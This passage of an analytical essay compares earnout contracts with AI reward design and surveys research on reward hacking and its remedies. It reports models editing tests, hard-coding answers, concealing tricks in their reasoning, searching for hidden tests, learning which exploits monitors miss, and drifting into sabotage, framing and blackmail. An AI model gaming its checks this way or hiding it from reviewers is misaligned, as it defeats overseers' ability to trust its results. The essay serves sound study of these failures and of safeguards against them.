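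| The designers plan to revise the terms | Borrower and lender renegotiate after an accounting rule changes | A developer adjusts the reward after watching the system |
| Someone else will fill the gap | A judge interprets "reasonable efforts" | A person grades the cases a program can't |
| Somebody gains from leaving it out | A seller avoids raising a problem that would lower the price | A designer hides some information so that the system learns more general skills |

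In a real case, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it circled a group of targets without ever finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that strategic silence is the weakest parallel, because designers don't bargain with a model over its reward, but they add that a more advanced system might withhold information to keep its designers from changing its reward.

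They conclude that faulty rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them. When one side's decisions not covered by the contract matter most, economists usually recommend making that side the owner. If the sellers had kept the water-testing company, they would care about its profits without an earnout. The rough equivalent for a system that tags photographs on a social network would be to reward it for the network's growth and advertising revenue too. But those are also metrics, and the system could learn to raise them in ways the company would dislike.

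### The vase

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human mover whose contract didn't mention vases would walk around it. The mover knows that a court might make them pay for the vase, that the employer might fire them, and that breaking it would be embarrassing. These outside rules and institutions act as an implied term of the contract.

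Programming the robot never to break a vase wouldn't solve the problem. Breaking the vase might be right if the boxes contain equipment for badly injured patients, but even then it might be wrong if the vase is sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want the robot to predict which actions the community would condemn, and to count that condemnation against those actions. They conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need outside norms of this kind.

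Earnouts suggest a limit to the argument that outside norms fill the gaps in a contract. Delaware's Supreme Court refused to read a De Novo clearance into the Auris contract, although the change would have made little practical difference. Courts often hold companies with good lawyers to the terms they wrote, so outside norms may do less to protect an earnout than to protect a vase that a robot's reward function doesn't mention.

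Language models can often predict what people would condemn, but they don't always give that enough weight when they act. When METR asked o3 whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, o3 answered no every time.

### Applying the comparison to language models

Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, extend the argument to language models, with Gillian Hadfield as a co-author. They define a contract as a pair (*a*, *r*), where *a* is the model's action and *r* is the reward function. Developers often can't write *r* directly, so they estimate it from people's choices between two answers. If the answers have rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, the standard formula is:

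*chance that a person prefers the first answer* = *e*^*r*₁ / (*e*^*r*₁ + *e*^*r*₂)

People should prefer an answer whose reward is one point higher 73% of the time. Because they compare only a limited number of answers, the rewards for unusual answers are extrapolated, and a model can exploit the errors in them.

Stańczak and colleagues look to three areas for ways to fill such gaps. Social norms could keep a model from recommending a bar in a place that prohibits alcohol. Welfare economics offers ways to combine the preferences of people who disagree. Approaches drawn from law and politics include giving a model written principles for criticizing its own answers and having models debate in front of a human judge.

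The paper deliberately leaves the technical details to others. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) criticizes the 2018 argument as mostly conceptual and formulates the relationship between designer and model as an optimization problem.

Parts of the comparison seem strained. Stańczak and colleagues say that a model implicitly rejects the contract if training fails to produce the desired output. But a model that fails to learn hasn't refused anything, unlike a buyer who rejects a contract and keeps its money. Stańczak and colleagues also warn against taking the metaphor too literally, because it draws attention to completing the contract and away from who writes it. LaCroix (2026) similarly argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that a system can do exactly what its developer wants and still serve one group at the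 expense of others. Buyer and seller both sign an earnout, but most people affected by a model had no part in choosing its reward.

### Damages and scores

A buyer that breaks its promises may have to pay damages years later. A model in training has no money to lose, so the developer can only change its scores. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who observe that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize".

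A developer can deduct any number of points for cheating, whereas contract damages normally only cover the other side's loss. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task earns one point 10% of the time, and a trick earns one point unless the grader catches it. If the grader catches 30% of tricks and deducts five points for each, a trick averages −0.8 points and an honest attempt averages 0.1. But deductions can't discourage a trick that the grader never detects, while a court can still order a buyer to pay for a breach discovered long after the earnout period.

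Gaming is therefore more likely in training than under a contract when the grader misses it. The best counterargument is that a developer who discovers the gaming later can retrain the model to change that behavior directly, whereas contract damages only make gaming more expensive.

People who use economics to think about future AI also disagree about enforcement. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that fears of humans losing control to AI agents don't fit the economic literature on agency failures. Stuart Armstrong replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* that this literature is relevant only if institutions can detect and punish abuses by powerful AI. A commenter on *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, a 2020 post about the dispute, argued that a reward needs no court because it sets the system's motives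 directly. If it does, it still enforces what the designer wrote, even where that differs from what the designer meant.

### Aims that training can change

An earnout changes what the buyer gains from each decision but not what the buyer wants, whereas training can change what a model is disposed to do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the relationship between designer and system as cooperative in principle, because the designer sets the goal. LaCroix likewise holds that an AI system has no inherent values that could conflict with its designer's.

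*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) disagrees, citing evidence that agents built on language models acquire goals of their own, such as self-preservation, and deceive people. If they do, the economics of conflicting interests applies to them directly.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, offer a way to express the difference. They use λ for the degree to which the score, rather than the designer's real objective, drives a model's behavior. If *w* is what a quality is worth to the designer and *r* is its weight in the reward, the model gives it this weight:

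*a quality the grader measures*: λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*

*a quality the grader doesn't measure*: (1 − λ)*w*

For example, a coding model might divide its effort between passing tests and making the code easy to maintain, when the grader measures only the tests. The designer values both equally, so *w* is 1 for each, and *r* is 1 for the tests. If quality rises with the square root of effort, the model divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights.

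| λ | Weight on passing tests | Weight on easy maintenance | Share of effort on easy maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 39% |

The designer would want 50%. Training that lowers λ brings the model closer to that figure without any new measurement, as if an earnout could make the buyer care about the sellers. But Wang and Huang's main model holds λ fixed, and a faulty reward could raise λ. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, a model that learned to cheat on coding tests also tried to sabotage research. Because training can change a model's aims, it can make gaming less or more likely, depending on which behavior is rewarded.

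Companies' aims can change too, but training can change a model much faster, and the change then applies to every copy. In a company, a large sales bonus attracts people who care about bonuses, and employees can come to feel ashamed of breaking a rule they once resented.

### A missing opponent

Every dollar the water-testing company's sellers gain from an inflated figure comes from the buyer, so the buyer has good reason to check it. When a model earns an undeserved point, there is often no opposing party to object. The developer wants accurate scores but may have millions to check, so gaming is more likely.

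*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) points out that disputes also make law more complete, as courts settle real cases and precedents accumulate. The principles that developers write for their models have traditionally been short, with few worked examples, though they are growing longer.

A developer can create an opponent for the model being trained, for example through the debates that Stańczak and colleagues describe. But opponents distort results too, since a model rewarded for finding faults may invent some. When only one side can influence a score, the errors it causes mostly raise the score, so the developer at least knows to suspect high scores.

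### Millions of attempts

A buyer runs the acquired business through its earnout period once, while a model in training may make millions of attempts under the same reward. If the model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a trick on each attempt, it has about a 0.1% chance of finding it in 100 attempts but is almost certain to find it in a million. Each rewarded success then makes the model more likely to use the trick again. A buyer's lawyers can search the contract for gaps deliberately, but repeated attempts can uncover gaps that nobody thought to look for.

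LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, explain why searching for the best outcome under a set of rules often ends at the edge of those rules. If a company already makes as much profit as the law allows, and repealing a law would let it make more, it must be operating at that law's limit. The best solution also lies on the boundary set by the constraints in many simple optimization problems, but not in every problem. They conclude that broad principles, which people apply with judgment, may work better than precise rules for both companies and AI.

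Repetition makes gaming more likely at first, but it also makes gaming easier for the developer to detect. The same odd command in 5,000 transcripts is hard to miss, while one late shipment during an earnout looks like an ordinary business decision. The developer can then change the reward without the model's consent, unlike a lender, who needs the borrower's agreement to change an existing loan.

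### Evidence of purpose

In the Krafton case, the judge could read the chief executive's messages and hear testimony. The nearest equivalent for a language model is the reasoning it writes before it acts. Kolt and colleagues caution, however, that methods of monitoring this reasoning are often unreliable and don't adequately explain a model's outputs. They add that legal concepts such as intent don't apply straightforwardly to AI.

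This difference affects the remedies more than the amount of gaming. A training program can lower the score for editing a test file regardless of the model's reason, whereas sellers who rely on an anti-avoidance clause have to prove the buyer's purpose. Purpose matters more for predicting what a model will do next. A model that misread its instructions may only need clearer ones, but one that set out to deceive the grader may also deceive customers. *Governing AI Agents* argues that AI agents often cause harm through incompetence, while human agents often do so through disloyalty.

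Developers can also collect evidence that no court could, since nobody can rerun J&J's merger of its two robot projects without the earnout. They can give a model the same task a hundred times and change only whether the task appears to be scored. If the model edits the tests in 40 runs when the task appears to be scored and in 2 when it doesn't, the prospect of a score is probably the reason. But a model may detect such experiments and behave differently in ordinary use.

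### What greater capability changes

In the earlier model of effort and distortion, *k* is the cost of distorting a metric relative to the cost of real effort, and distortion accounts for 1/(*k* + 1) of the result. A more capable AI model may find tricks more easily, which would lower *k* and raise distortion's share. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's 2022 finding that more capable agents often scored higher on a faulty reward and lower on the true objective.

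Capability also makes honest work easier. If honest work and distortion both become half as hard, *k* stays the same, and the model produces twice as much of each at the same reward rate. The share of distortion rises only if the difficulty of distortion falls faster than that of honest work.

Better checking raises *k*, because a trick takes more effort when the model has to hide it from a careful grader. If *k* starts at 1, distortion is half the result. If distortion then takes a quarter as much effort relative to honest work, *k* falls to 0.25 and the share rises to 80%. But if better graders also multiply the effort of distortion by eight, *k* becomes 2 and the share falls to a third.

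Wang and Huang expect checking to fall behind as models gain tools. The developer has to check each tool and also many pairs of tools, because the model may combine them badly. If 40% of pairs need checking, a model with 10 tools requires 28 checks and one with 20 tools requires 96. If a developer could afford 14 checks for the 10 tools and doubled the budget for the 20, coverage would fall from 50% to 29%, assuming the cost per check stayed the same. If better AI halved that cost, the developer could afford 56 of the 96 checks, or 58%.

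Wang and Huang also conjecture that, beyond some level of capability, a model will put effort into making its work harder to assess. They have not proved this, and existing economic models offer little help. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* reports that an extensive search found only two papers that model the person delegating a task as less rational than the agent. Researchers could test the conjecture by strengthening the model and the grader separately and measuring how much gaming goes undetected.

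## Which contractual safeguards carry over to rewards and evaluations?

Most clauses that protect an earnout have a counterpart in how developers train or test a model. Researchers have tried many of these in experiments since 2025. The case for the others is based on analogy with contracts.

| Contract safeguard | Counterpart in AI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Worked calculation | Sample answers, each with the score it should get | Yes |
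| Fixed accounting methods | Graders with version numbers | Yes for tests, in altered form for training |
| Anti-avoidance clause | Instructions that state the purpose, and penalties for exploits | In altered form |
| Independent measurement | Hidden tests and a grader the model can't change | Yes |
| Graduated payment and cap | Partial credit and limits on training | In altered form |
| Information rights | Review of the work as well as the result | Yes for tests, in altered form for training |
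| Efforts standard | Comparison with a rubric or a reference model | In altered form |
| Clawback | Correcting a score after finding an exploit | Yes for tests, no for training |
| Renegotiation | Revising the reward during training | Yes |

### Sample answers and fixed graders

A worked calculation shows buyer and seller how a definition applies to actual numbers. A developer can check a grader the same way, by scoring sample answers before training starts. The samples should include bad answers, since scoring an empty response would have revealed the fault in τ-bench's airline tasks.

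Zhong and colleagues used this check on the impossible tests they built from SWE-bench. An honest program should fail every such test, so they ran the original human fix and an empty fix against each test and discarded any that either fix passed. They removed 8.8% of the tests with one changed answer and 3.4% of the contradictory ones.

Sample answers reveal only the faults that somebody thinks to look for. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a broader effort that included removing leaked solutions from the training tasks, searching for exploits before training and auditing throughout training. It uncovered many exploits that the developers had not seen in training and that their cleaning had missed. These results show that checking finds faults, and it is safe to infer that checking also reduces gaming.

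Fixed accounting methods keep a change of method from looking like a change in the business. Evaluators can get the same protection by giving each combination of tests and grading program a version number and comparing scores only within a version. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a new grader accepts five correct answers that the old one wrongly rejected. A model that scored 70 now scores 75 without having changed. This argument for version numbers is an analogy, but the arithmetic is the same as in the Chicago Bridge dispute.

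In training, a grader that never changes gives the model a fixed target. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) examines training against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for judging an answer. As training against the same rubric continued, results on tasks unlike those in training first improved and then got worse. The paper proposes scoring a random selection of the criteria at each step. A seller would not agree to an earnout whose definition the buyer chose at random, but a developer doesn't need the model's agreement. For training graders, keeping a record of each version is therefore more important than keeping the grader the same.

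### Stating the purpose

The closest equivalent of an anti-avoidance clause is an instruction that states the task's purpose and specifies what to do if the tests conflict with that purpose.

Stricter instructions almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on Zhong and colleagues' short contradictory tasks, but they lowered o3's cheating rate only from more than 85% to 33%. The loosest of the four sets of instructions told the model to pass all the tests. The strictest told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to shape its code to fit a flawed test. All four banned editing the tests, so the ban alone did little to prevent cheating.

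The effect was much weaker on large projects, where strict instructions reduced cheating from 66% to 54% for GPT-5 and from 55% to 50% for Claude Opus 4.1. Large projects have vaguer descriptions and more files, and the models also had more tools, so the experiment doesn't show why the effect was weaker.

Newer models give mixed results too. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, gives these rates for impossible tasks:

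| Model and task | No instruction against cheating | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, operating a computer | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 24.0% | 31.6% |

The last row may be chance, but it is a reason to test an instruction on each model before relying on it.

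Giving the model another way to finish worked better than strict instructions alone. When Zhong and colleagues let models end a large contradictory task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Scores on the ordinary tasks fell only slightly, so the models were not giving up whenever the work was hard.

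### Instructions against a reward

Those experiments tested models after training. During training, the reward can reinforce behavior that an instruction prohibits. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four models on coding tasks with a grader that three known tricks could fool. The instructions described the tricks and ranged from requesting to prohibiting them. Prohibitions delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it. When asked, one model could still identify the tricks as cheating, yet it described its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating.

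Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, compared several remedies for cheating on one task. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it could edit both the puzzle and the program that checked the answer. They first trained it on another model's solutions, about 1.2% of which involved cheating. Without a remedy, reinforcement learning then brought its cheating rate to 96%. Every remedy kept the rate below 20%, but the effects on honest work differed greatly.

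| Remedy | Honestly solved puzzles |
|---|---|
| Strict ban in the instructions | Fell to zero |
| Milder ban | Settled near 40% |
| Permission to cheat during training | Fell at first, then partly recovered |
| Penalty for cheating | Recovered and kept improving |
| Removing the cheating examples beforehand | Reached about 78%, the highest |

Under the strict ban, the model stopped cheating but also stopped solving puzzles, so a measure of cheating alone would have made the ban look successful.

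### Penalties for exploits

In the same experiment, an honest solution earned one point and a cheating one earned 1 − *p*, where *p* was the penalty. If *h* is the chance that an honest attempt succeeds, honest work pays better when:

*h* > 1 − *p*

For honesty to yield the higher reward, the model had to solve more than a quarter of the puzzles under the largest penalty, 0.75, and more than three-quarters under a penalty of 0.25. Larger penalties worked better, as these thresholds imply. They also reduced cheating on a separate set of programming problems, from 38% to 15% of the solutions that passed the visible tests.

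Khalifa and colleagues could detect every instance of cheating because it always involved editing a file. Most graders lack such a clear signal. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, penalized a small model whenever an imperfect monitor detected an exploit. The model still learned to cheat in most of the training runs with realistic monitors.

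The kind of mistake a monitor made mattered more than the number of mistakes. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right 90% or 70% of the time and made their mistakes at random. These worked at least as well as the realistic monitors, even when the realistic ones had been more accurate before training. Against the 90% monitor, an exploit earned about 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. A model can learn which exploits a real monitor tends to miss, but it can't learn to predict random mistakes. Penalizing detected exploits can then leave the undetected ones in place, and a falling detection rate may only mean that the monitor is missing more of them.

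Penalties can still help. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an earlier version of this research, found that its best remedies performed about as well as training without the loophole.

### Permission to cheat

Developers can also allow an exploit during training. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues trained a model on programs that hard-coded the answer to one visible test. In one version, the training instructions asked for code that would pass that test and fail on other inputs. When the model was given new problems without that request, it cheated less and solved more than a model trained on the same programs under ordinary instructions.

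Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) explained why with a simpler example in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title. They trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. They argue that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to change how it answers in general.

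Giving a model permission to cheat can also stop the cheating from spreading to other misconduct, as in Anthropic's 2025 experiment. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) repeated that experiment with a different model on 103 programming problems that had incorrect tests. The model learned to cheat almost every time, with or without permission. Without permission, it also became more likely to engage in other misconduct, such as framing a colleague for a violation or using blackmail to prevent monitoring. With permission, its misconduct scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

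Jose and Stastny cite another attempt to repeat the experiment, which found no measurable benefit. Permission to cheat may also work only if it is given with the task. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, and it came to endorse that view. But once it had learned to cheat, it behaved worse than a cheating model not trained on the documents.

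### Why forbidding and permitting can both help

Forbidding an exploit reduces cheating, and permitting it reduces other misconduct. These findings are compatible because the instructions apply at different times and the researchers measured different things.

| | Stated intent | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|
| When the instruction applies | While a finished model does a task | While training changes the model |
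| What it tries to change | What the model does now | What the model learns from a reward |
| Main result | Less cheating on the task | Less misconduct elsewhere, and sometimes less cheating later |

Rewarding a model for a forbidden edit also teaches it to disobey, whereas a model with permission gets the same reward for following instructions. Similarly, someone hired to test an office's locks by breaking in learns a lot about locks without learning that burglary is acceptable.

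A developer can therefore permit an exploit in a training environment with a known weakness and forbid it everywhere else. Wichers and colleagues tried this by asking for hard-coded programs in training and, in some tests, for a general solution afterward. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Anthropic used inoculation prompting to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and that the method only partly protects against cheating itself during reinforcement learning.

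The main danger is that the misconduct returns when a later instruction resembles the one used in training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that even an instruction with the opposite meaning could bring it back. If a model was trained under "You may cheat on these tests", a customer's "You may not cheat on these tests" might trigger the misconduct. This example is an inference, since their experiments trained models to imitate example answers rather than to earn rewards. The risk was lower when GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers, as models do in reinforcement learning. The original instruction then produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers, and the opposite instruction produced none.

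Wichers and colleagues found that changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" in one instruction made it much less effective. Anthropic notes that more rounds of training sometimes weakened the protection.

Leaving the permission out of some examples can improve on standard inoculation. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) took examples without the unwanted behavior, 5% of the total, and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. They gave these examples varied ordinary instructions and kept the permission in the rest. In all six experiments, the resulting models showed less of the unwanted behavior under ordinary instructions than models trained with standard inoculation. On average, they also kept more of the behavior the researchers wanted.

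### Hidden tests and separate graders

A seller who distrusts the buyer's figures wants someone else to check them. The equivalent for a model is a grader it can't edit and tests it can't read. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Giving the models read-only access to the tests restored their performance on ordinary tasks, but they could still write special cases for the tests.

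The result is near zero partly because a model can't write a special case for an impossible test it has never seen. Hiding the tests may not remove the tendency to cheat, since models in Gui's experiment searched the computer for hidden tests.

Hu and colleagues checked their models' programs with a second grader that blocked the three known tricks. When the instructions described the tricks, pass rates rose during training under the original grader but stayed near zero under the stricter one. When models had instead learned about the tricks from documents, some passed the stricter grader too, mainly by hard-coding the test answers, which worked because both graders used the same inputs. Similarly, a buyer can mislead an independent accountant who asks only the questions the buyer prepared for.

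*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, ranging from a small data-reading program to an operating system kernel. Visible tests checked each feature separately, and hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's scores on the hidden ones were 43 to 48 percentage points lower. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs instead of a working compiler.

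The largest gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Connecting features is hard, so some failures must be ordinary mistakes, and Zhao and colleagues go too far in treating the whole gap as reward hacking. Khalifa and colleagues explicitly avoid counting every such failure as cheating. Either way, the customer gets a broken program, and the hidden tests reveal it.

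Hidden tests carry over well and may work better than in a contract, since a buyer would rarely accept an earnout with a secret definition. They become less effective if the developer also uses them for the reward, because the model then learns something about their contents from every score.

### Partial credit and limits on training

Partial credit, like a graduated payment, reduces the gain from crossing a threshold. Suppose a legitimate program passes eight of ten tests on average but passes all ten only 10% of the time, while a shortcut always passes all ten. If only a perfect score is rewarded, the shortcut raises the average reward from 10% to 100% of the maximum. If each test earns equal credit, it raises the average from 80% to 100%.

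| Reward | Average for honest work | Average for the shortcut | Attempts using the shortcut after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point for passing all ten tests | 0.1 | 1 | 99% |
| A tenth of a point for each test | 0.8 | 1 | 13% |

The last column uses the same simplified model of training as the prime-number example and assumes the shortcut is initially used in 2% of attempts. The result is inferred from arithmetic and has not been tested experimentally. The closest evidence comes from Wong and colleagues, who found less cheating when they added easier problems, which also raise the average reward for honest work. Their coding reward already gave half a point for a program that ran and three points for passing the tests, so a little partial credit was not enough to prevent cheating.

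Partial credit has the same drawback as a sliding earnout. The model can gain by faking one test instead of having to fake all ten.

A cap would limit the reward for implausibly good results. In METR's graphics task, an uncapped reward for speed would favor a routine that appeared to finish instantly. Capping the reward at the fastest speed that experts consider possible would remove any gain from appearing faster than that, but a model could still fake speeds up to the cap. This is also an inference by analogy.

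Developers can also limit how long they optimize. Zhao and colleagues found that giving agents more attempts to improve a program did not remove the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests, and sometimes widened it. But stopping early gives up honest improvement. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, use a few smaller training runs to predict when cheating will take over. They changed the order of the training tasks and found schedules that ran 96.6% longer without cheating taking over.

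### Reading the work

Sellers ask for the buyer's records because a single figure doesn't show how the buyer produced it. Similarly, a developer can read the program a model wrote and the commands it ran. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, AI reviewers caught 86–89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42–65% on large projects, where a reviewer has much more to read.

The model's written reasoning is a less reliable record. Hu and colleagues compared programs that had definitely cheated with the reasoning the models wrote beforehand. Two models hid or disguised the trick about 30% of the time and two others almost always, although the researchers had not trained any of them to conceal it. Reviewing the programs themselves reduced the number of cheating solutions the system delivered, but reviewers also rejected some genuine ones.

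Review matters more when agents reuse each other's work. Hu and colleagues showed models five programs written by an agent that had learned to cheat. Claude Opus 4.7 then used the same trick in 74% of its own programs on new tasks, while GPT-5.5 used it in 0.2%.

Reviewing the work is therefore a good safeguard for evaluations. It needs more care in training, because if the reviewer's verdicts affect the reward, the model can learn to fool the reviewer too. One response, similar to an outside audit, is to use a second reviewer whose findings never affect the reward.

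### Rubrics and reference models

An efforts clause helps when the result is hard to measure well. AI developers have the same difficulty measuring the quality of essays and medical advice, so they often have a judge model apply a rubric.

A model can satisfy each criterion and still do bad work. Suppose a rubric for biographies gives a tenth of a point for each fact and up to one point for the share of facts that are true. A biography with 18 true facts earns 2.8 points, and adding 12 invented facts raises its score to 3.6. Wong and colleagues saw this kind of behavior when they rewarded a model for detail, accuracy and quality. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an earlier case in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to impress the judge.

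Judges' biases are hard to study because several usually operate at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge to see when a model began to exploit them. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts. Neither approach gives a judge a way to recognize good work that the rubric doesn't describe.

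The other standard in efforts clauses is a comparison with what some company would normally do. A developer can compare the model with a reference model, usually a copy from before training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* adds a penalty if the two models interpret the words of the task differently. In simplified form, training maximizes:

*reward* − *β* × (*difference from the reference model on the task's wording*)

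Here *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The model's answer can change freely. On three tasks where ordinary training produced cheating rates of up to 100%, the method kept the rate below 3% without reducing accuracy. It only loosely resembles an efforts clause, because it holds the model to its earlier reading of the task rather than to a level of effort. It would therefore probably help less if the reference model already cheated.

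### Correcting a score and revising the reward

If an evaluator discovers that a model cheated on 10 of the 70 tasks it passed, the evaluator can lower its score to 60. This correction needs only a record of the work and is easier than recovering money from a seller.

A reward is harder to take back than an earnout payment because it has already changed the model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless answers. Misconduct almost disappeared in ordinary conversation, but it was about ten times as common, at 0.41%, when the instructions resembled the original coding tasks. That rate is low, but testing only ordinary conversation would have missed the difference.

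Khalifa and colleagues found that removing bad examples before training works much better. They had kept 15,599 solutions that passed their tests, and fewer than 200 of these involved cheating. With those removed, cheating stayed near zero through all the later training. In contract terms, this is closer to checking the accounts before paying than to a clawback.

Renegotiation has a more direct counterpart in penalties added during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that looks for new exploits as training proceeds and penalizes them. In counseling and creative writing, it allowed longer training and produced better answers than the original reward alone. Retraining the reward model on the discovered exploits did not prevent reward hacking. The penalty method can respond only after an exploit appears, much as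 lenders responded to Serta.

### Revising a specification

Suppose a developer wants a coding agent to calculate the water-testing company's earnout, and writes:

> Write a function that calculates the earnout from EBITDA. You earn one point if it passes the three tests in the test folder.

The tests expect a payment of $0 at EBITDA of $1.5 million, $2.5 million at EBITDA of $2.5 million, and $5 million at EBITDA of $3.5 million. A correct function passes, but so does one that stores those three answers or one that returns $2.5 million for any EBITDA between $2 million and $3 million. The agent could also change the tests. If a test contained a mistake, the agent could earn the point only by writing a wrong function or cheating.

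The developer adds four safeguards and rewrites the instruction:

> Write a function that pays the sellers $5 for each $1 of EBITDA above $2 million, up to $5 million. It must work for any EBITDA, including amounts not in the visible tests. If a test contradicts this rule, stop and report it. You will not lose points for a correct report.

| Safeguard | What it catches | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
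| Sample answers: score a correct function, an empty one and one with three stored answers | The stored answers earn a full point, so the tests are too weak | Faults that no sample exposes |
| Hidden tests: run 300 random EBITDA figures between $1 million and $4 million on a separate machine | Stored answers, the function with only three payment levels, and edits to the visible tests | Searches for the hidden tests |
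| Stated purpose and a way to stop | Pressure to satisfy a mistaken test | An agent that ignores the instruction |
| Review of the code and commands | Searches for hidden tests and code written for the grader | Exploits the reviewer misses, and honest work it rejects |

The example is invented, so the table shows what each safeguard should do, not measured results. The function with only three payment levels is right for EBITDA below $2 million and above $3 million, so it would pass about 200 of the 300 hidden tests. Partial credit could therefore reward an incorrect function, so the developer should require it to pass all 300.

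None of the four safeguards catches an omission from the developer's specification. The sale agreement adds back to EBITDA the $200,000 cost of moving the factory, but the developer forgot to mention it. The sample function, the hidden tests and the reviewer all follow the developer's rule. With EBITDA of $2.3 million before the add-back, an honest agent's function calculates a payment of $1.5 million, although the agreement entitles the sellers to $2.5 million. To find the omission, someone has to compare the specification with the agreement, then correct the rule and score the function again.
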